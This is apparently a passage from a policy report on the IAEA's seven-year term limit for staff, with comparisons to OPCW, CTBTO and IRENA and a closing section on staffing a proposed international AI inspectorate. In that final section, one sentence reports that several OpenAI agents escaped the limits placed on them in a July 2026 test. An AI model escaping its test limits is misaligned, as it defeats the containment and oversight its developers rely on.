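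The change moved much of the work from checking whether a state's declaration was correct to judging whether it was complete. Carlson writes that this requires substantial qualitative judgement, whereas the older work was more quantitative. It also requires inspectors and analysts to work together much more closely. Findlay said at a 2023 VCDNP book launch that the agency has since improved how it trains and debriefs inspectors.

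The Action Team had already worked this way in Iraq. It compared technical reports, tens of thousands of telexes, purchase records, interviews and water samples until they formed a consistent account of the programme. That took until 1997, even with rights of access that no state would grant voluntarily. Former team members disagree about how useful environmental sampling was. Baute considers the analysis of particles in wipe samples one of the most effective verification tools. Kelley thinks it added little in Iraq and reports that samples contaminated at the IAEA led to false accusations against the country. The agency later introduced strict controls against contamination.

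Turnover became a problem in this kind of work. At the end of 1993 so many people left the Action Team that only its leader remained to provide continuity. The newcomers had to rebuild the team's knowledge of Iraq, and this led them to record it in databases. By late 2002, Baute writes, he was almost the only senior member left from the inspections of 1994 to 1998, but with the databases and some returning inspectors the team addressed most of the outside concerns about Iraq within three months. According to Kelley, what the agency had learned in Iraq also allowed it to send its own centrifuge experts to Libya when that country gave up its weapons programme in 2003.

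The agency did less to preserve what it learned in South Africa, where its staff verified in 1993 that the country had dismantled its nuclear weapons. Kelley, who took part, says that in the late 1990s the agency lost the files on the daily work, and that it shredded some of them after they turned up in 2008. By 2023 all the inspectors had retired and many had died.

The agency exempted inspectors from the seven-year limit until around 2008 or 2009. By then it had spent more than a decade moving their work away from accounting, which had made long experience of a country more valuable.

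## Ways to keep knowledge inside the agency

The IAEA can help newcomers learn faster and preserve more of what departing staff know, or it can let some specialists stay longer. Most of the measures it has tried keep the seven-year limit. In the turnover model, cutting the time newcomers take to become competent from two years to one raises the share of time that competent staff fill a post from 67 to 80 per cent. Lengthening the tour of service from seven years to twelve would produce the same gain.

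### Teaching newcomers faster

The IAEA has had a separate training section for safeguards since 1980, and new inspectors used to start with a ten-week introductory course. The IAEA later described the course as three months long, and according to the 2025 vacancy notice for inspectors, new recruits would receive six months of structured training. The six months may include sessions that used to come later, but newcomers probably also have more to learn than they used to.

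Courses work best for teaching knowledge that is already written down, such as an inspector's legal rights or how to use a detector. The IAEA's slides for the introductory course list the questions that a state evaluation has to answer: whether all the information about the state's nuclear programme is consistent, whether the picture of that programme is complete, and whether there is enough information to draw a conclusion. A newcomer can learn these questions in an afternoon, but experienced staff took five years to answer them for Japan.

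Field exercises come closer to teaching judgement. *IAEA Additional Protocol Complementary Access Pilot Course* (Boyer, 2006) describes a two-week course in which 12 inspectors and five instructors spent several days at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, practising what Boyer calls the "art" of complementary access. The course can teach inspectors how to approach a large, unfamiliar research site, but not the history of a particular country, and it needed one instructor for every two or three inspectors.

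Rockwood and colleagues want more training in dealing with people, including what inspectors may ask for and how to ask for it. This would help with the complaints about inspectors who did not know the limits of their rights.

The seven-year limit increases the demand for training. When the agency had about 250 inspectors, it trained 20 to 30 new ones a year, according to the IAEA. If numbers were steady, the average inspector stayed for roughly eight to twelve years. If all of the roughly 275 present inspectors left after seven years, the agency would have to train about 39 a year. JIU found that the agency spent 0.38 per cent of its regular budget on training of all kinds in 2010, while many other UN organisations typically spent about 1 per cent.

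Whether the longer course helps is hard to say, because the best estimate of time to competence predates it.

Mentoring can pass on some of what a course misses. A newcomer who works beside an experienced inspector sees which discrepancies the inspector ignores and which he stays longer to investigate. GAO reported that the agency's work is so specialised that new staff needed mentoring even when they arrived with advanced degrees and work experience. Under a strict limit, though, the mentors would have less than seven years' experience at the agency.

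Recruits could learn some of the job before they arrive. Rockwood and colleagues suggest that member states train inspector candidates, and the United States already prepares specialists for the agency through its Next Generation Safeguards Initiative. The agency's own traineeship, which dates from 1983, now lasts ten months. According to the IAEA, it is meant for young professionals from countries with little or no nuclear fuel cycle, and combines mentoring with practical work at nuclear plants.

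One trainee, Nangonya, came from Namibia, a major uranium producer where fewer than a dozen people had significant nuclear expertise. He joined the programme in 2002 and was then hired as an inspector. The traineeship therefore also helps with the shortage of qualified candidates from developing countries. Neither the traineeship nor government training can cover the agency's confidential country files, so even well-prepared recruits have to learn these after they join.

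### Handing over before someone leaves

The simplest way to hand over a post is for the old and new holders to work together for a while. The IAEA has often hired too late for this. In 2011, by JIU's figures, managers took an average of 15 weeks to draft a vacancy notice, and the agency took another 23 to advertise the post and approve an appointment. The total of 38 weeks was down from 63 in 2008 but well above the target of 23. At the 2011 pace, a manager who wanted a three-month overlap would have had to start about a year before the departure, or earlier if the recruit had to give notice elsewhere, but the agency usually knows about departures that far ahead.

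The harder problem is paying two people for one post. In the turnover model, replacing a six-month vacancy with a three-month overlap raises the share of time that the post has a competent holder from 67 to 74 per cent. Competent time and salary cost both rise by 11 per cent, so the agency would get no more competent time for its money unless the handover also helped the newcomer learn faster. If it cut the learning period from two years to 18 months, the share would reach 81 per cent.

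A three-month overlap between departing and incoming staff would do little for inspectors, because newcomers would spend all of it in the classroom. It makes more sense for laboratory staff and analysts who can start work at once. For inspectors, it is more practical for the remaining members of the state evaluation group to pass on the departing inspector's knowledge to the replacement.

The Department of Safeguards has developed a series of interviews for specialists who are about to leave. According to *Knowledge Management in the IAEA Department of Safeguards* (Konecni, Carrillo de Fischer and McCullough, 2014), staff from a knowledge management team talk to the departing specialist and to co-workers or people who use the specialist's work. The team helps the supervisor decide what knowledge the department most needs to keep, choose ways to pass it on, carry out the transfer and check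 how well it went. The methods include briefings, question-and-answer sessions, written notes and storytelling (Konecni, Carrillo de Fischer and Martinez, *Knowledge Management in the Department of Safeguards*).

Interviews that ask departing staff for stories can capture knowledge that handover notes omit, because experienced people often remember what they know as cases. For example, an analyst might work out in her second year that a plant's figures for uranium received run slightly high every winter because its scale drifts in the cold. She may not think to put this in a handover note in her seventh year, but she may well mention it if a colleague asks about the strangest discrepancy she ever had to explain. The interviews still miss whatever neither she nor the interviewer thinks of, and they don't capture the skill of noticing the next odd pattern.

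Konecni and Carrillo de Fischer (2016), in *Knowledge Management in the IAEA Department of Safeguards*, describe the interview-based method as a systematic plan for people who retire or reach the end of a contract. A person who resigns at short notice may leave before anyone can finish the interviews. Konecni and colleagues found the method time-consuming but the most effective way to capture what the department needed. They based this judgement on several years' experience rather than measurement, and they had developed the method themselves.

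Handovers across the agency were poor when it began to organise them. It set up a steering group for knowledge management in 2011 and adopted a policy in May 2012. That year, JIU heard that important staff had left without preparing key documents for their colleagues, which in some cases had seriously disrupted work and hurt the agency's reputation with its partners. The agency has since become an adviser to other organisations with the same problem and has published a guide for them, *Knowledge loss risk management in nuclear organizations* (2017).

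### Records and the people who keep them

The state evaluation report is the agency's main written record on a country. It gives the next group the conclusions and the evidence for them. It is probably a weaker record of explanations that an earlier group considered and dropped, or of suspicions that nobody could support well enough to put in writing.

The Action Team's use of its databases in Iraq in 2002 is the best evidence that records can make up for staff who have left, though returning inspectors also contributed. The agency lost the South African files and later shredded some of them, which shows that an archive needs someone to look after it.

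The agency has made one unit responsible for preserving knowledge in a single field, covert nuclear trade. According to *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009), it set up the Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit in November 2004, after Libya's secret weapons programme had exposed an international network of suppliers. The unit analyses everything the agency knows about such networks and maintains the agency's institutional memory of covert purchases. From 2006 the agency also asked governments for details of exports they had refused and suspicious orders that companies had not filled. It had approached about 20 states by the end of 2007.

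A central unit suits this kind of information because a single clue means little to the team that follows one country. If a pump manufacturer turns down an odd order in 2006, the buyer's name may become important only when it appears in another country's file ten years later. But somebody must still recognise the connection. Tarvainen, who headed the unit, recalls that the IAEA had picked up weak signs of Libya's programme before Libya disclosed it, but did not clearly understand whether they were important. The unit's own professionals are also normally subject to the seven-year limit. Tarvainen believed that the unit's work with inspectors had improved the agency's ability to interpret weak signs, but he gave no count of cases.

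Software can do part of the work of recognising sensitive nuclear items. The trade analysts have used a program that searches legal and technical handbooks and matches these items with the customs codes under which countries record their trade. Experts drew up the tables of matches, so newcomers can use their knowledge without rediscovering it. Rockwood and colleagues argued in 2019 that artificial intelligence should help analysts rather than replace them. Language models have since become far better at searching and summarising large archives, which makes old reports more useful to new staff, but they cannot recover what nobody recorded. The agency also releases sensitive information only to people who need it for their work, so a tool that searched every country's files for every user would break its confidentiality rules.

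### Bringing people back

Rehiring former specialists preserves the judgement that records and interviews miss, at least while they are willing and available to work. The IAEA hires consultants on special service agreements, though former staff may be only a small share of its roughly 280 consultants.

The arrangement lets a retired analyst spend a month with her successor or help with a country that has reopened an old file. The inspectors who returned for the Iraq work in 2002 are the best example of its success. But it can also be an expensive way around a personnel rule, as with the environmental sampling expert whom the agency turned down at 62.

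It also makes it easier to put off finding a permanent replacement. Findlay reports criticism that consultants provided free of charge by member states distort proper personnel management. These consultants and experts on loan can fill a gap, but their governments decide how long they stay. If the agency wants a former inspector's independent judgement, it should pay the inspector itself.

### Choosing who stays longer

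The proposals to change the limit differ mainly in who would stay and who would decide. Rockwood and colleagues would let good performers serve longer in specialised posts, such as those of inspectors, environmental sampling analysts and material balance analysts.

Suppose that people hold 30 per cent of posts for 25 years each and the other 70 per cent for seven. The share of posts that becomes free each year is

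0.30 × 1/25 + 0.70 × 1/7 = 0.012 + 0.100 = 0.112, or 11.2 per cent

If everyone leaves after seven years, annual turnover is 14.3 per cent, or about 39 of 275 inspectors. If about 31 left each year instead, the agency would still have nearly four-fifths as many openings for new people.

| Who stays how long | Yearly turnover | Departures from 275 inspectors | Post-time with a competent holder |
|---|---|---|---|
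| Everyone leaves after 7 years | 14.3% | 39 | 67% |
| 30% of posts for 25 years, the rest for 7 | 11.2% | 31 | 74% |
| Everyone leaves after 10 years | 10.0% | 28 | 76% |
| 90% of recruits stay 25 years, the rest 7 | 4.3% | 12 | 89% |

*Illustration only, with two years to competence and six months' vacancy. Turnover and departures ignore the vacancies.*

The agency benefits most from keeping people longer in the jobs that are slowest to learn. In the model, replacing a seven-year tour with a 25-year career raises the share of time a person works competently by more than 50 percentage points in a job that takes five years to learn, but by only about nine in a job that takes six months. Either change removes the same number of openings, so the benefit per lost opening is more than five times as large in the job that takes five years to learn.

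The 30 per cent in the example is also modest. Someone with a 25-year career needs a long-term contract only for the last 18 years, so about 22 per cent of staff would hold one at any time, far fewer than in 2011. The agency could therefore probably have protected all of its hardest posts within its informal 40 per cent ceiling, just by choosing different recipients.

Offering long contracts for some posts would require a firm criterion, since every manager can argue that a good colleague's post needs continuity. A reasonable one is how long the job takes to learn and how many other people can do it. Independence should suffer less in these posts than in some others. An analyst in Vienna rarely deals with plant managers, and with a long contract she does not have to look to her government for her next job. An inspector who stayed for 25 years would need to change which countries she inspects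 from time to time.

Findlay recommended smaller changes in 2012. He thought the rotation policy served the agency well on balance and wanted to keep it, but with better procedures to stop the agency from dismissing key people by mistake. Critics usually cite the case of an experienced American technician at the Seibersdorf laboratory, whom the agency let go although his skills were irreplaceable and the US government protested. Findlay believed such misjudgements were rare. He also wanted better succession planning, faster recruitment, and more freedom for the Director General to attract and keep critical staff with money and other incentives.

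These changes would be easy to accept because they would barely affect turnover and recruitment. They would help most in the rare cases where one person's departure does great harm. The financial incentives carry some risk to independence, because governments already lobby the Director General over appointments and could lobby over the incentives too.

Findlay also quotes the agency's external auditor, who wanted more than 40 per cent of staff to be long-term, with a common approach across the agency. If "common" meant the same share in every department, this could reduce the number of long-term staff in safeguards. At 45 per cent, about 38 of the department's 419 professionals in 2011 would have lost their long-term contracts.

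The JIU accepted the rotation policy and recommended only that the Director General apply the existing criteria strictly and fairly and keep a written record of each decision. This would have helped in the case of the two equally good specialists, one of whom had to leave, because someone would at least have had to record a reason.

### Making it easier to keep people and to dismiss them

In 2010, Goldschmidt proposed a bigger change that would let new staff choose between the present system and a contract like those in private companies. The second type of contract would become open-ended after a one-year probation. The agency could then end it at any time, provided it gave a fixed period of notice and paid compensation that rose with length of service. Goldschmidt argued that this would let the agency keep its good specialists and dismiss the poor ones.

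Given the choice, a scientist on leave from a national laboratory might prefer a guaranteed three years, while an engineer with a family might want a job with no end date. If half of all recruits took the open-ended contract and stayed for 25 years, turnover would be about 6 per cent, less than half the rate under a strict seven-year limit. Recruitment would fall by the same proportion unless managers did dismiss people.

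IAEA managers rarely document poor performance, and the ILO Administrative Tribunal would probably expect reasons and a fair procedure for ending an appointment, whatever the contract allowed. Without better appraisals, the plan would probably lead to near-permanent employment.

The effect of open-ended contracts on independence would depend on how the agency used its power to end them. An inspector whose contract has no end date has less reason to please a future employer, but if the Director General can dismiss her with a few months' notice, a government that dislikes her findings could lobby for her dismissal. Requiring a panel to approve each dismissal would reduce that risk, but would also make weak staff harder to remove.

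Extending contracts based on performance, which Rockwood and colleagues propose as an alternative to strict rotation, has a similar weakness. If managers wrote honest reviews, the agency would lose the people it needed least. If they approved nine recruits out of ten for a full career, turnover would drop to 4.3 per cent and the agency would have about 12 inspector openings a year instead of 39. Inspectors would also depend more on their managers' good opinion, which could discourage them from challenging findings their managers had signed. Using reviewers from outside the inspector's division would help with both problems. The agency could also start with a single three-year extension after the seventh year, which would limit the damage a generous manager could do.

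### Moving people without losing them

Rotating staff within the agency would leave turnover in each team high, but colleagues could still consult specialists who had moved. If rotation moved inspectors between countries, it would also protect their independence better than the other options. It would do less to bring in new staff, because the agency would need outsiders only when somebody retired or resigned.

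The IAEA already has some of the arrangements it needs. JIU describes a scheme of short reassignments at the same grade or one grade higher, longer moves, and an agreement on exchanges with other UN organisations. The main obstacle is the rule that a new tour of service must involve duties unrelated to the previous ones. If the agency dropped that rule for scarce specialities, an enrichment analyst could spend seven years on one group of countries and another seven on a different group.

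Rockwood and colleagues also suggest voluntary or compulsory sabbaticals, during which safeguards staff would work at national nuclear facilities that had agreed to host them. An inspector could catch up on current plant technology and bring that knowledge back to Vienna. But if she needs two years of a seven-year tour to become competent and spends another on sabbatical, she gives the agency four fully useful years instead of five. Sabbaticals make much more sense for someone who will serve for 12 or 15 years. The host should be in a country that she does not inspect, so that she does not return to check her former colleagues' accounts.

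### What governments have accepted

The US government has pressed for exceptions for about two decades. In February 2006, the State Department told GAO that it would urge the IAEA to use its discretion more widely where personnel rules threatened critical safeguards work. After an international panel made about 100 proposals on staffing, the department helped set up an informal "Future of the Agency" committee to plan how to carry them out. By February 2010, the main success it could report was the consensus on a higher retirement age.

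According to Findlay, a commission of eminent persons convened by the IAEA's Director General proposed in 2008 that he be free to offer indispensable specialists higher salaries and career employment. The agency relaxed the limit slightly but kept the policy, and it still had professionals on final contracts in June 2025.

Governments that gain from turnover, such as those of developing countries, have little reason to support reducing it. In the example with 30 per cent of posts, the Director General would have about eight fewer inspector jobs to offer each year. Raising the retirement age also delayed some openings, but it affected every nationality and followed a UN-wide change.

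Findlay wrote in his 2012 policy brief that almost every reform of the agency needs at least the tacit support of member states. Even governments that dislike the limit have been slow to pay for the alternatives. The Board of Governors repeatedly cut funding for a planning office the Secretariat had requested, although the office could have helped forecast which skills the agency was about to lose.

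Reserving long-term contracts for the jobs that take longest to learn would avoid most of these disputes, because the number of openings would stay the same and the Director General already decides each case. Opposition would come from within the Secretariat, because as long as the number of these contracts is capped, giving one to a second environmental sample analyst leaves one fewer for programme managers.

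## Term limits in other international technical organisations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which opened in The Hague in 1997, is probably the IAEA's closest counterpart. Its inspectors verify that states destroy their declared chemical weapons and that chemical plants do not make new ones. The OPCW also limits service to seven years, but its member states set the terms of every exception, whereas the IAEA's Director General can keep a specialist longer without asking governments. OPCW members have been adding exceptions for more than two decades.

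### A limit with a turnover target

On 2 July 1999 the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, in which all members sit, adopted Staff Regulation 4.4. The regulation made the OPCW a "non-career organisation" with no permanent contracts and a seven-year limit on total service. The first contract normally lasts no more than three years, and extensions are supposed to become "progressively more difficult" to get. The Director-General may exempt linguists and locally recruited general service staff.

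The Conference left it to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, to decide when the seven years began. According to Fauth, the Council decided in March 2003 to count from 1999, the date of the regulation. Earlier service did not count, so someone who had joined in May 1997 would reach the limit in July 2006, after more than nine years. Everyone else who had been on the staff in July 1999 would also reach it then, so the OPCW risked losing all of them at once.

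A month later the Conference set a target that would spread these departures out. From 2003, an average of one-seventh of the staff covered by the limit had to turn over each year (OPCW, 2003). A strict seven-year limit normally produces that rate, but nobody at the OPCW could reach the limit for another three years. Unless enough people resigned, the Director-General could meet the target only by refusing to extend the contracts of staff who had not yet reached the limit, which the Conference confirmed was allowed. At one-seventh a year, about half of the posts would turn over before July 2006.

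The OPCW used a first-in, first-out system to choose which staff would leave. Someone who joined in May 1997 and left in May 2004 had worked there for seven years, but fewer than five of those years counted officially. Some of those who left "early" had therefore served about as long as later recruits would be allowed to.

The Conference also let the Director-General keep some staff beyond seven years to protect the organisation's finances and operations. This power was due to expire on 1 January 2009, and everyone who had served more than seven years was to leave by the end of that year.

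### The Tribunal's rulings

OPCW staff challenged both the seven-year limit and the turnover target before the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which rejected their case in Judgment 2407 in February 2005. The complainants in Judgments 2452 to 2455 then argued that the OPCW had not properly justified its decisions and that the target was not part of their contracts. The Tribunal dismissed these complaints for the reasons it gave in Judgment 2407, where it had treated the target as a reasonable way to implement the limit.

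Fauth objects that this deprived staff of the right to rely on their contracts. He has a point, because Regulation 4.4 bases extensions on performance and the need for a person's skills, not on who arrived first. But under the same regulation, staff have no right to expect renewal, and the OPCW needed some way to avoid a mass departure in 2006.

The complainant in Judgment 2456 won because the OPCW had his start date wrong. He had joined on 5 January 1998, but the data sheet the Director-General relied on gave 24 May 1997. The error made it look as if he had served more than seven years and moved him forward in the order of departure. Fauth thinks he should have received at least one more year. The Tribunal awarded him a year's salary, less what he had earned elsewhere in that time, plus €15,000 in moral damages and €10,000 in costs.

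Fauth (2008), in *Semi-Annual Review*, lists another complaint about the OPCW's tenure policy that the Tribunal dismissed (Judgment 2660). The OPCW's written limit therefore withstood legal challenge much better than the IAEA's unwritten practice with translators had in 1994.

### Two decades of exceptions

The power to keep staff longer was due to expire in 2009, but in 2006 the Conference extended it to 29 April 2012, the Convention's final deadline for destroying declared weapons. The OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* calls this extension "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". In November 2011 the OPCW's members used the same words when they extended the power again, to 29 April 2016. This time they restricted it to the inspection of destruction work and capped total service at ten years.

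The exception was therefore available when Syria joined the Convention in 2013, during its civil war, and the OPCW had to verify the removal and destruction of its chemical weapons. An inspector who had joined in 2005 could stay until 2015 instead of leaving in 2012. A review of lessons from the mission published by the OPCW attributes the mission's success partly to the experience of the staff. This is weak evidence for longer contracts, because inspectors also bring experience from earlier careers in armies and the chemical industry.

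An OPCW inspector who joined for the first Syrian mission in 2013 would normally have left in 2020. In May 2026, Newsday reports, the OPCW announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had turned up in Syria. Longer-serving inspectors might not have found them any sooner, because the discovery depended on access to undeclared sites, which inspectors gained after the fall of Bashar Assad. The OPCW had run its Syrian operations on an interim basis for a decade. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes plans for a permanent Office of Special Missions with a core staff. The office would provide a permanent place for the old files, although the limit would presumably apply to its professionals too.

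In December 2014, with the extensions due to end in 16 months, the Conference agreed to let former inspectors return. Under OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014), the Director-General could rehire them for up to three years if no other qualified candidate was available. They had to spend a full year away first, and rehired inspectors could make up no more than 20 per cent of all inspectors. The members called this measure exceptional too, and renewed it in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. The rules now require only "a break in service" instead of a full year away. Since 2024 the 20 per cent cap has applied to authorised posts rather than serving inspectors, which allows more rehiring when posts are vacant. Some exception for inspectors has apparently been in force since July 2006, when staff could first reach the limit.

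In the turnover model used for the IAEA, filling a fifth of posts with returning inspectors on three-year terms raises the share of time that posts are held by competent staff only from 67 to 70 per cent, even if the returning inspectors need no time to relearn the job. It also raises annual turnover from 14 to 18 per cent, because they leave again so soon. Rehiring makes more sense for filling a sudden gap in senior staff.

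The OPCW had such a gap in 2023. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) reports that 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their regular tenure that year. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) had already forecast a shortage of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024, partly because the pandemic had left newer inspectors with too few inspections to qualify for promotion. An inspector who joined at the start of 2020 spent about three of her seven years in this period of reduced inspections, and that time still counted towards the limit.

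The waves of departures from the OPCW in 2016 and 2023 are probably connected. People who left in 2023 after a normal tour had joined in about 2016, when the last extensions expired. If the OPCW lost many inspectors then and replaced them at the same time, the replacements would also have left together, and another wave would be due around 2030.

Member states had discussed wider exceptions for years, most recently from 2020 to 2022. In 2023 the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama held five meetings on the subject. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) describes broad support for modest changes, with several delegations citing the IAEA and the nuclear test-ban organisation as examples. But some delegations blocked a proposal to rehire former staff of all kinds because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions.

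The resulting decision, OPCW (2023), lets the Director-General grant one-year extensions for up to three years beyond the limit, in no more than ten posts at a time. Staff must have an excellent record, including in sharing their knowledge. In March 2025 the Council accepted general rehiring after all. Under OPCW (2025), up to 20 former staff at a time may hold posts for a second seven-year term, normally after three years away. They must compete with other candidates and can return only once. The OPCW officially remains a non-career organisation, but a specialist could now work there for 14 of 17 years.

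### The test-ban and renewable energy bodies

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. *国際機構における職員任期政策と職員の身分保障問題*, a Japanese study of staff tenure, counts the CTBTO and the OPCW among the few international bodies with a non-career policy. The study says such policies are thought to prevent bloated organisations and rigid working habits, but it raises the problem of continuity.

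The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) collected the tenure rules of five organisations when it wanted to relax its own. According to IRENA's *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021), an administrative directive sets the CTBTO's seven-year maximum, while its staff regulations simply leave renewals to the Executive Secretary. The CTBTO can make an exception to retain "essential expertise or memory", but only after a panel has compared the person in the post with other candidates. This test is stricter than judging the specialist's work alone, because an excellent specialist may still be replaceable. Former staff can return after more than a year away.

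The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) limits how long international staff can stay in one post as well as in the organisation. They may serve ten years in total, but most professionals can spend no more than seven in the same post, and those at grade P5 no more than five. The OSCE can therefore bring a new person into a post while keeping the previous holder elsewhere in the organisation for a few more years.

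IRENA also normally limits staff to seven years, with one possible extension of up to two years. Unusually, the limit covers general service staff as well. In January 2017 the member states let everyone then on the staff serve up to four more years, so some people could stay for 13 years. IRENA was still young, and without this change many of its first recruits would have reached the limit within a few years of each other, much as at the OPCW.

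In May 2021 the Director-General of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) told its Council that term limits made the agency "very vulnerable to losing valuable institutional knowledge". All 151 staff would have to leave within ten years. Any limit shorter than ten years would have this effect, and the turnover alone does not show that the agency's work would suffer.

IRENA's Director-General proposed to exempt general service staff from the term limit and to let professionals move to open-ended contracts after at least five years of satisfactory service, if that was in the agency's long-term interest. The terms for professionals closely follow those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). IRENA argued that it would still get new people because about 60 of its staff were in project and other posts without secure funding. The Council was to give guidance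 before the Assembly of all members decided.

IRENA estimated that keeping its 111 professionals longer would save $4.2 million over ten years, or about $3,800 a year for each post. The IAEA's Secretariat, by contrast, had calculated that rotation saved about €5,400 a year for each post. The estimates probably conflict because newcomers start on lower pay, but the organisation has to recruit them and pay for their predecessors' moves home. Both amounts are small, since IRENA's saving was only about 2 per cent of what it expected to spend on these staff.

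### The four limits compared

| | OPCW | CTBTO | IRENA | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for professional staff | 7 years | 7 years | Normally 7 years | Normally 5 years, at most 7 |
| Legal basis | Staff Regulation 4.4, adopted by member states | Administrative directive | Staff Regulation 5.4, adopted by member states | Staff Rule 3.03.1, issued by the Director General |
| Main exceptions | Linguists; up to 10 extensions; rehired inspectors; up to 20 other rehired staff | Essential expertise or memory; rehiring after more than a year | One extension of up to 2 years | Long-term contracts until retirement; rehiring after more than a year |
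| Turnover target | One-seventh a year from 2003 | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Later changes | Extensions until 2016; rehiring of inspectors from 2014; wider exceptions in 2023 and 2025 | Directive revised twice | Up to 4 more years for staff serving in January 2017; open-ended contracts proposed in 2021 | Inspectors covered from about 2008 or 2009 |

*Sources: OPCW, IRENA; for the IAEA's inspectors, Rockwood and colleagues.*

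In the texts that IRENA collected, the IAEA's seven-year maximum appears in the Staff Rules, which the Director General writes, so he could probably change it without the Board of Governors. A notice to staff from May 1993 already set seven years as the maximum, so ElBaradei may have formalised the limit but did not invent it. The notice let people start a new tour in an unrelated job, an entitlement that the Tribunal enforced in Judgment 2437. Under the Staff Rule in IRENA's 2021 collection, however, all continuous service counts towards the seven years, whatever the job, so changing jobs no longer seems to be a way around the limit.

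The OPCW is a better example than the IAEA of what a strict limit does. It can extend the service of at most ten people at a time, whereas about 375 IAEA professionals had long-term contracts in 2011. The OPCW applied its limit to inspectors from the start but repeatedly made exceptions, whereas the IAEA exempted inspectors at first and included them later. If the IAEA now grants its inspectors few long-term contracts, it should expect a shortage like the OPCW's in 2023, although the IAEA's hiring is probably more evenly spread.

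The OPCW's members kept the limit every time they discussed it, even when they accepted that inspectors were in short supply. Some feared that rehiring would hurt under-represented regions, and developing countries would probably raise similar objections to longer service at the IAEA. Small, capped and regularly reviewed exceptions therefore seem more likely to win support at the IAEA than abolishing the limit.

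None of these organisations has shown that its limit made its technical work worse. The OPCW's decisions give the number of departing inspectors but no figures for mistakes or missed weapons, and IRENA's warning came from a secretariat arguing for its own staff's job security. The jobs also differ, since an OPCW team leader learns largely by carrying out inspections, while an IAEA country specialist may need years with a single state's file. Better evidence may come from the OPCW, whose Director-General must now report annually on how the new flexibility affects the Secretariat's performance. The most useful figures would compare inspections led by rehired team leaders with those led by newly promoted ones.

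## What a term limit would do in an international AI inspectorate

No international body inspects AI systems yet. Several researchers have proposed one, often called an "IAEA for AI". Its founders would have to decide how long inspectors may stay, and the IAEA's seven-year limit would be an obvious one to copy. But some of the knowledge an AI inspector needs would go out of date much faster than most of a nuclear inspector's, and some would probably take just as long to build.

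### What an "IAEA for AI" would do

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would have two tasks. It would share access to AI and its benefits, and it would write safeguards for frontier AI (the most capable and expensive models) and monitor compliance with them. Governments would build up the agency in phases, starting by evaluating frontier models (testing what they can do and what harm they could cause) and linking their national AI safety institutes more closely. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. States could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.

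Other proposals rely more on hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting governments stop any training run above a set amount of computing power, using limits built into chips, a registry of where chips go, and audits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues for a multilateral body with a job similar to the IAEA's, using chips that can prove what they have been running.

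Governments are still far from creating an international AI inspectorate. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two bodies that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, a scientific panel to assess evidence and a forum where countries discuss AI governance, but neither is an inspectorate. Interest in an inspectorate may be growing. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies backed a call to slow AI development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

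The proposals give more attention to powers and technology than to staff. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from the IAEA, the OPCW and three other arrangements. It concludes that governing bodies need strong technical expertise to keep up with breakthroughs, but leaves the question of how to get it to future research. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts should meet regularly to revise the computing threshold, which would bring in current knowledge without employing anyone full-time. None of Belfield's five phases is about recruitment or tenure, but the agency he proposes would grow out of the national institutes and would probably borrow or hire its first inspectors from them.

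### How fast the knowledge ages

The case for short terms is that knowledge of frontier AI can go out of date within months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve all of the environments, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. An inspector who joined in March and spent six months in a classroom, as new IAEA inspectors do, would have started work in September with an understanding of AI's limits that would be badly wrong by November.

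Costs change quickly too. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If an inspector had learned in 2022 which organisations could afford to run such a model, that knowledge would have been out of date two years later.

These figures show how fast the models change, which is not quite the same as how fast an inspector's knowledge loses value. Once models have mastered a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and somebody has to design a harder one. An inspector who knows how to design tests, and how a result can mislead, still has a useful skill after any particular test is obsolete.

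Much inspection work depends on this kind of slower knowledge. An inspector learns which records a developer keeps, which employee can explain a gap in them, what she may legally demand, and how each company has behaved before. For example, in July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits placed on them in a test, according to House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter asking the UK's AI minister for an update. Years later, an inspector who had followed that case would know what the company disclosed at the time and how long it took, and could compare this with its account of the next incident. Spotting concealment also takes practice, and some of the signs barely change with technology. In Iraq in 1991, the best judges of the evidence were still people who had worked on nuclear bombs in the 1940s.

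A half-life shows how far apart the two kinds of knowledge could be. If knowledge loses half its value in every half-life and its holder does nothing to renew it, then

share still useful = 0.5^(years since joining / half-life)

Suppose that technical knowledge of frontier models has a half-life of 1.5 years and knowledge of how to inspect has a half-life of 15 years. After seven years, 4 per cent of the technical knowledge a recruit brought with her would still be useful, compared with 72 per cent of her inspection knowledge. Nobody has measured either half-life, so these numbers only illustrate the gap. They also leave out what she learns after joining, which is probably most of what she will ever know about inspecting.

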